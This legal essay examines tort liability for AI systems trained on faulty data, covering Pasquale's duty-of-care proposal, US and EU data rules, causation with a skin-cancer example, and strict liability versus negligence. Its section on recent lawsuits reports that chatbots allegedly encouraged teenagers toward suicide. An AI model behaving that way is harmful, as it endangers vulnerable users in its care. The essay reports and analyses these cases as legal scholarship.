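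The article ends with what Pasquale calls a "duty of legal competence". American lawyers have a professional duty to understand the technology they use, and he argues that technology firms often have a matching duty to understand the law. A video-hosting service needs to know the basics of copyright, and a maker of health-record software needs to know HIPAA. He derives this duty from existing rules that make one party responsible for another's violation, so it describes what those rules require more than it creates a new tort. It would stop a vendor from leaving all the legal checks to its customers, but it would help with data quality only if there are laws on data quality.

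### Data rules in December 2026

The nearest American equivalent to the standard Pasquale wanted is about to disappear. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including the data it learned from, the patients it is meant for, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, calls it "voluntary" in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), but HHS (2023), the federal health department, reported that certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals.

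In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule. Nonalgorithmic recounts ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the information's actual readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. The FDA's review of medical devices also does not cover many of these tools, which leaves only the non-discrimination rule for them.

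A patient harmed before 28 December could still cite the old requirements. If the harm occurred later, the developer can answer that the responsible agency decided they were not worth the cost. The patient could reply that developers had been able to supply the information for almost two years, so it was plainly feasible. Hospitals can also demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. But even the full rule required developers only to describe their data and set no standard for its quality, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its sepsis alert was trained on very few elderly patients.

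Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a standard for the data themselves. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices, so it covers most of Pasquale's examples. The European Commission's draft required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues call these goals unrealistic. "Complete" is ambiguous, since it could mean one fact about everyone or every fact about one person. A developer can be sure that data contain no errors only if it already knows the truth about what it is measuring. Paywalls or privacy law may block access to some of the data it needs, and data that were good when collected become outdated as the world changes.

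They also distinguish errors that push results in one direction from those that only add noise. Random lens flare in photographs matters a great deal for a self-driving car, but less for a tool that only makes suggestions to a person. This fits negligence well, because the care required depends on the danger. These critics are not opposed to Pasquale's general approach. They want liability to be the main way of regulating AI, with firms required to know what their inputs were and how to retrain a system that breaks the law.

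The final text of Article 10 meets part of the criticism. It requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This is workable, but a judge must still decide what is sufficient and possible, which is close to deciding what is reasonable. Article 10 is more useful for identifying what to ask about the data than for judging whether the answers are good enough.

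The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, so a lawyer has to check which date applies to a given system. An American court could treat Article 10 as evidence of what a careful developer can do, but would not have to follow it. In Europe, a proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants get a developer's documentation, and courts would have presumed a lack of care if the developer refused to hand it over. The EU abandoned the directive in 2025, and Kierans and colleagues consider it unclear whether claimants will now get access to the documentation.

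California's AB 2013 is in force, but it requires much less. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to Californians have had to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover the sources of the data, when the developer collected them and whether they include copyrighted or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law on free-speech and other constitutional grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but did not settle whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed, and a ruling was likely later in the year, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

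If the software counted as generative AI, the collection dates could help someone like the ambulance caller, who could learn from the summary before suing that the recordings stopped in 2020. But the law requires only a "high-level" summary, which need not reveal how many speakers had a particular accent. Software that only classifies moles would probably not need a summary. A developer that posted no summary would have broken the law, but that violation would not have caused the accident, so it would prove little about the developer's care in choosing data.

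Kierans and colleagues argue that courts need not wait for binding rules, because voluntary standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. They rely mainly on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Their claim is sound if it means that a court may treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care, much as the court in Maine would treat a professional code. But they go too far when they infer that many leading AI companies are already in breach of duty because the companies seem to have no plan for halting a dangerous project. NIST lists such a plan as a suggested action and tells firms to apply the framework "as best suits their needs", so a vendor with an old voice database could say it had done that.

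## How to prove a claim, and when another rule fits better

Even if a court decides that the vendor with the 2020 voice database took too little care, the caller whose ambulance went to the wrong street still has to show that this carelessness caused the harm. The vendor may also argue that a contract protects it or that someone else is to blame. Pasquale offers much less on these issues than on the standard of care.

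### Whom to sue

The caller could sue the ambulance service that chose the software, the vendor that trained it, or the company that collected the recordings. Pasquale focuses mostly on the vendor. He thinks the law must give healthcare providers a reason to make their data suppliers deal with known biases. A hospital can pressure a supplier it pays, but not strangers who posted a data set online years ago.

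Jerrold Soh (2023), in *Duties for datasets*, argues that placing every duty on the firm that provides the finished system does not protect people enough, and that the supplier of a data set might also owe victims a duty of care. His case studies are the ImageNet photo collection and OpenAI's GPT models. He considers such a duty more appropriate when, for example, the supplier intends the data for a risky use, actively influences what the system produces, and publishes the data without safety restrictions or warnings. A firm that sells labelled emergency calls for training dispatch software comes close to this description if it does not disclose which accents it left out, unlike a university that posts holiday photographs for research on object recognition.

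A duty on suppliers could discourage people from sharing data for free. But a supplier could meet much of the duty with little effort by stating what the data lacks. Such a warning would also help the caller's claim against the vendor, because the vendor could hardly deny knowing about a gap its supplier had described.

A negligence claim against the right defendant still fails if negligence law does not cover the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that negligence imposes a duty to avoid causing economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. This is a problem for Pasquale, whose examples include job applicants rejected because of a biased hiring tool or a stolen medical file. They have lost wages but have no physical injury, so their negligence claims could fail before anyone looked at the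 data. They might do better under discrimination or privacy law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release an AI agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as defrauding a customer. Many unfair rejections would probably still fall outside this wider duty.

### Contracts and excuses

A hold-harmless clause is an agreement between the vendor and the hospital, so a patient who never signed it can ordinarily still sue the vendor. Depending on the wording, the hospital may then have to cover what the vendor owes. If it does, the patient still gets paid, but the vendor, which is best placed to fix the software, has much less reason to do so.

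Pasquale answers disclaimers with a comparison to food that relies on the reasonable-expectation test. Under this test, a restaurant is liable when a diner chokes on a bone in a fish fillet if a diner would not reasonably have expected the bone, even though bones are natural in fish. Similarly, a vendor might say that every data set has gaps, and a court could reply that nobody expects emergency software to fail on a common regional accent. However, the test belongs to product liability, where a claimant often does not have to prove carelessness, so the comparison supports a stricter rule than the negligence that most of the article is about.

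The vendor might also argue that it is no more to blame than the makers of Word, whose product is a "blank slate", or the parents of a criminal, who is an "independent entity". Pasquale responds by pointing to what developers already know about the risks and by describing how a typical system works. A hiring tool that analyses voices predicts an applicant's performance from the records of past employees with similar voices. Somebody chose those employees and decided what counted as good performance, so the tool was not a blank slate when the customer bought it.

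An AI system's autonomy is no better as an excuse. In his blog post *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, Soh argues that people determine the training data, code and setting that dictate what a system does. This answers the conventional argument, which he examines in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, that makers cannot easily be liable because the system acts autonomously. Ramakrishnan notes that California has since passed a law that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A developer there can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

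The comparison with Word is fairer for a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses to write a ransom note. It does not help a developer whose software misses a cancer, because the patient and the doctor were using it for what it was sold to do.

### Would better data have made a difference?

Pasquale says that attention to data would "clarify some critical issues of duty and causation", but he gives no test for causation. The usual test is whether proper care by the defendant would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. If software missed a patient's cancer, the question is whether the same software would have caught it after training on adequate data.

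Suppose a system examines 100 patients with skin cancer and catches 70 of the cancers. Trained on better data, it would catch the same 70 and some of the other 30, but nobody can tell which ones.

| | Better data catch 20 more | Better data catch 10 more |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients whom the data harmed | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Chance that the data harmed any one of them | 67% | 33% |
| Claims that pass a more-likely-than-not test | All 30 | None |

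A claimant can win only if better data would have caught more than half of the cancers that the system missed. Suppose the system missed 30. If better data would have caught 20 of them, the firm pays all 30 patients, although its data harmed only 20. If better data would have caught 10, the firm pays nobody, although its data harmed 10 people. Some American states avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical malpractice cases by letting patients recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. Under that rule, each of the 30 patients in the second case would receive a third of full damages, and the total would equal ten full awards, which matches the harm. A court might not extend that rule to a software company.

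The Stanford measurements suggest that some real patients could pass the ordinary test. DeepDerm detected 69 per cent of cancers on light skin but only 23 per cent on dark skin. If better data had raised the rate on dark skin to 69 per cent, and the program still caught every cancer it had caught before, it would have caught 46 of every 77 cancers it missed on dark skin, or about 60 per cent.

Totals like these can mislead, because retraining a system may also make it miss cancers that it used to catch. Suppose the improved system in the invented example catches 90 cancers but misses 5 of the original 70. It must then catch 25 of the 30 that the old system missed, so the chance that it would have caught any one of those 30 rises from 67 to 83 per cent. An expert would do better to run both versions on the claimant's own photograph. A claimant suing a doctor has no such test, because no one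 can retrain the doctor and repeat the appointment. But training the same system twice can produce different answers, so the expert would have to repeat the training several times and count how often the resulting system caught the cancer. That is realistic for a small skin-cancer program but far too expensive for a large foundation model.

The patient must also show that catching the cancer would have changed the outcome. If earlier treatment would have saved only 14 of the 20 patients whose cancer would have been caught with better data, the chance that better data would have saved any one of the 30 drops to 47 per cent, and all the claims fail again.

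Courts sometimes relax the ordinary test. Ramakrishnan describes a federal appeals case, Zuchowicz v. United States, in which Judge Guido Calabresi allowed a jury to infer causation if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. A patient with dark skin could use this reasoning against a firm that trained its software almost entirely on images of light skin. Courts have also relaxed the rules for people whom asbestos made ill, many of whom could not otherwise have won against any manufacturer. These precedents are most persuasive when good evidence is impossible to get. If an expert has retrained the system and found only a 33 per cent chance that better data would have helped, it is harder to justify letting the jury infer that it would have.

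The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives claimants similar help. It treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which might include the AI Act's data rules once they apply. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with its own retraining experiment.

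Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Most AI systems now in use will therefore stay under the older rules for now. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so it would not help the rejected job applicants either.

### Strict liability, customary care or negligence

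Choi would not require an injured person to prove carelessness, at least for now. He compares AI with flying in the 1930s, when American lawyers classed it as "ultrahazardous". Flying had obvious advantages but was not yet common or essential, and operators had to pay for crash damage even if they had been careful. This strict liability faded as flying became safe and ordinary, and Choi expects the same to happen with AI.

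Choi thinks courts may later judge some of a developer's work by customary care, as they judge doctors. A jury would then ask only whether the developer departed from accepted practice in the field, and could not find the practice itself unreasonable. Choi reserves this rule for essential work that depends on uncertain judgement and causes some harm even when done competently. Without the rule, juries would find it too easy to blame a doctor whenever a patient died. Part of a developer's work might qualify, because developers choose many of a model's settings by trial and error. Where experts can agree on basic standards, Choi would return to ordinary reasonable care.

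Under a customary-care rule, the ambulance caller would lose if most competent vendors were still using 2020 databases in 2025, however cheap the newer ones were. An agency's data standards would count only if the profession had adopted them, which would defeat much of Pasquale's purpose. One advantage for clients is that they cannot sign away a malpractice claim, so a disclaimer would not protect the developer if they sued.

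Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees that strict liability is the better rule for now. But she doubts that judges can apply his conditions consistently. They would have to decide when uncertainty is "substantial" and when a service is "essential", and an early ruling could set the wrong standard as precedent for years. She also asks why one standard should cover everything a developer does. Courts sometimes hold even medical professionals to ordinary reasonable care, as when a pharmacist fills a prescription with the wrong drug.

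Data seem a good place to make that division. Choi himself describes much of the work of preparing data as mechanical, and a jury can ask whether anyone checked for pictures of dark skin without special deference to experts. Choi does not say this about Pasquale's proposal. He reports in one sentence that Pasquale wants duties of care for firms that rely on faulty data, and cites the article in four more footnotes about kinds of bad or biased data. He does not consider the hospital duties or the use of agency rules as evidence. Cuéllar's keynote had drawn on the other half of the article, about how agencies and courts work together.

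Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence as the main rule for foundation models. He argues that strict liability can suppress useful technology because developers pay for the harm they cause but do not collect all the benefits. Suppose doctors would catch 65 of 100 cancers and a program catches 70. The program finds 15 that the doctors would miss, but misses 10 that they would catch. Under strict liability, the developer might have to compensate those 10 patients but would receive nothing extra from the other 15. The developer might then withdraw a program that does more good than harm, or refuse to let doctors use it on the groups for whom it works least well. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if it had been careless.

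This is a serious objection to strict liability, but accepting it would leave the 10 patients to bear the harm from a technology that benefits others. Crootof argues more generally that if AI firms do not pay for the harm they cause, the public does, unless there is other redress. The objection is weaker against a duty to find out what is in a data set, because a careful firm can meet that duty and keep selling its product.

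Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a firm with less than a trillion dollars, choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the damage would be one trillion dollars in one case and five trillion in the other. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the firm either way, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer one might persuade a jury that the firm had been careful. The same logic applies to a medical start-up with little money.

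Gabriel Weil, another law professor, replies that a negligence claim fails when no known precaution would have prevented a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model despite such a risk can be careless. The two disagree mainly about behaviour that nobody can predict, whereas a developer can usually see by looking that a set of photographs includes too few people with dark skin.

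### Obvious malfunctions and recent lawsuits

A practical disadvantage of negligence is the cost of proving carelessness. To reduce that cost, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, that behaviour alone would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach a jury. The family would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The doctrine extends an old rule called res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been negligent.

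The doctrine would do little for most victims of faulty data. A missed cancer does not look like a malfunction, because even good software and good dermatologists miss some cancers. The fault shows up only when someone compares results across many patients. If the malfunction were obvious, a family could get its case to a jury without anyone examining the training data.

Recent lawsuits have mostly involved the obvious kind of failure. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. Her complaint also alleged that the company had trained on collections known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that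 the data were faulty or had contributed to the boy's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, according to a report that Ramakrishnan cites. The settlement left the question about the data unanswered, as Pasquale had predicted of AI disputes generally.

The suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan describes focus on testing. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch before Google. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. A rushed launch is easier to explain to a jury than a gap in a data set, and plaintiffs can prove it with internal emails and schedules. Copyright holders have challenged training data more directly, but in Choi's account they complain that developers had no licence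 for the data and that the developers' models reproduce it.

### Punitive damages and the incentive not to look

Pasquale mentions punitive damages only in his abstract, his introduction and a passing remark about car accidents. He does not explain how often a firm must rely on faulty data to deserve them, or what it must have known. The usual American standard, which Ramakrishnan quotes from the Restatement of Torts, requires conduct that is "outrageous" because of an evil motive or reckless indifference to others' rights. Repetition alone would not meet this standard. A vendor that made two honest mistakes with different databases should not face punitive damages, but one that ignored complaints from several ambulance services about the same accent might.

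To win punitive damages, a claimant needs evidence of what the firm knew, and the firm itself produces most of that evidence. If a company tests its skin-cancer software on dark skin and finds a problem, a claimant's lawyer can use the test record to show both causation and awareness. Ramakrishnan warns that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as it has discouraged makers of toxic substances. He is especially worried about advanced AI, because its developers have most of the expertise and everyone else relies on them to discover the dangers. Strict liability would not remove the problem, because proof of bad conduct could still increase the damages and the firm would still have a reason to avoid evidence of causation.

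The way a firm releases its product can also keep victims from learning what they need to prove a claim. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that criminals use in a cyberattack. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used it. If it lets people download the model, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. The developer is then less likely to be held liable for the riskier kind of release. Similarly, a firm that never labels its photographs by skin tone makes it harder for anyone to show that it knew about a gap.

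Mandatory records solve only part of this problem. If the law requires a firm to record where its data came from, as Pasquale proposes, the firm can no longer avoid knowing its sources. But even a complete list of sources won't show how many cancers the software misses on dark skin. The firm has to test for that, and as long as testing is optional, fear of punitive damages gives it a reason not to. A useful rule would require both the record and the test, and would penalize a firm that has no result, for instance by letting a jury assume that the result would have been bad.

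Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. He doubts that changing liability rules will be enough, and wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. A legislature could also limit punitive damages for a firm that finds a fault, reports it promptly and fixes it. The firm would still have to compensate the people harmed, but testing would carry less legal risk than not testing.
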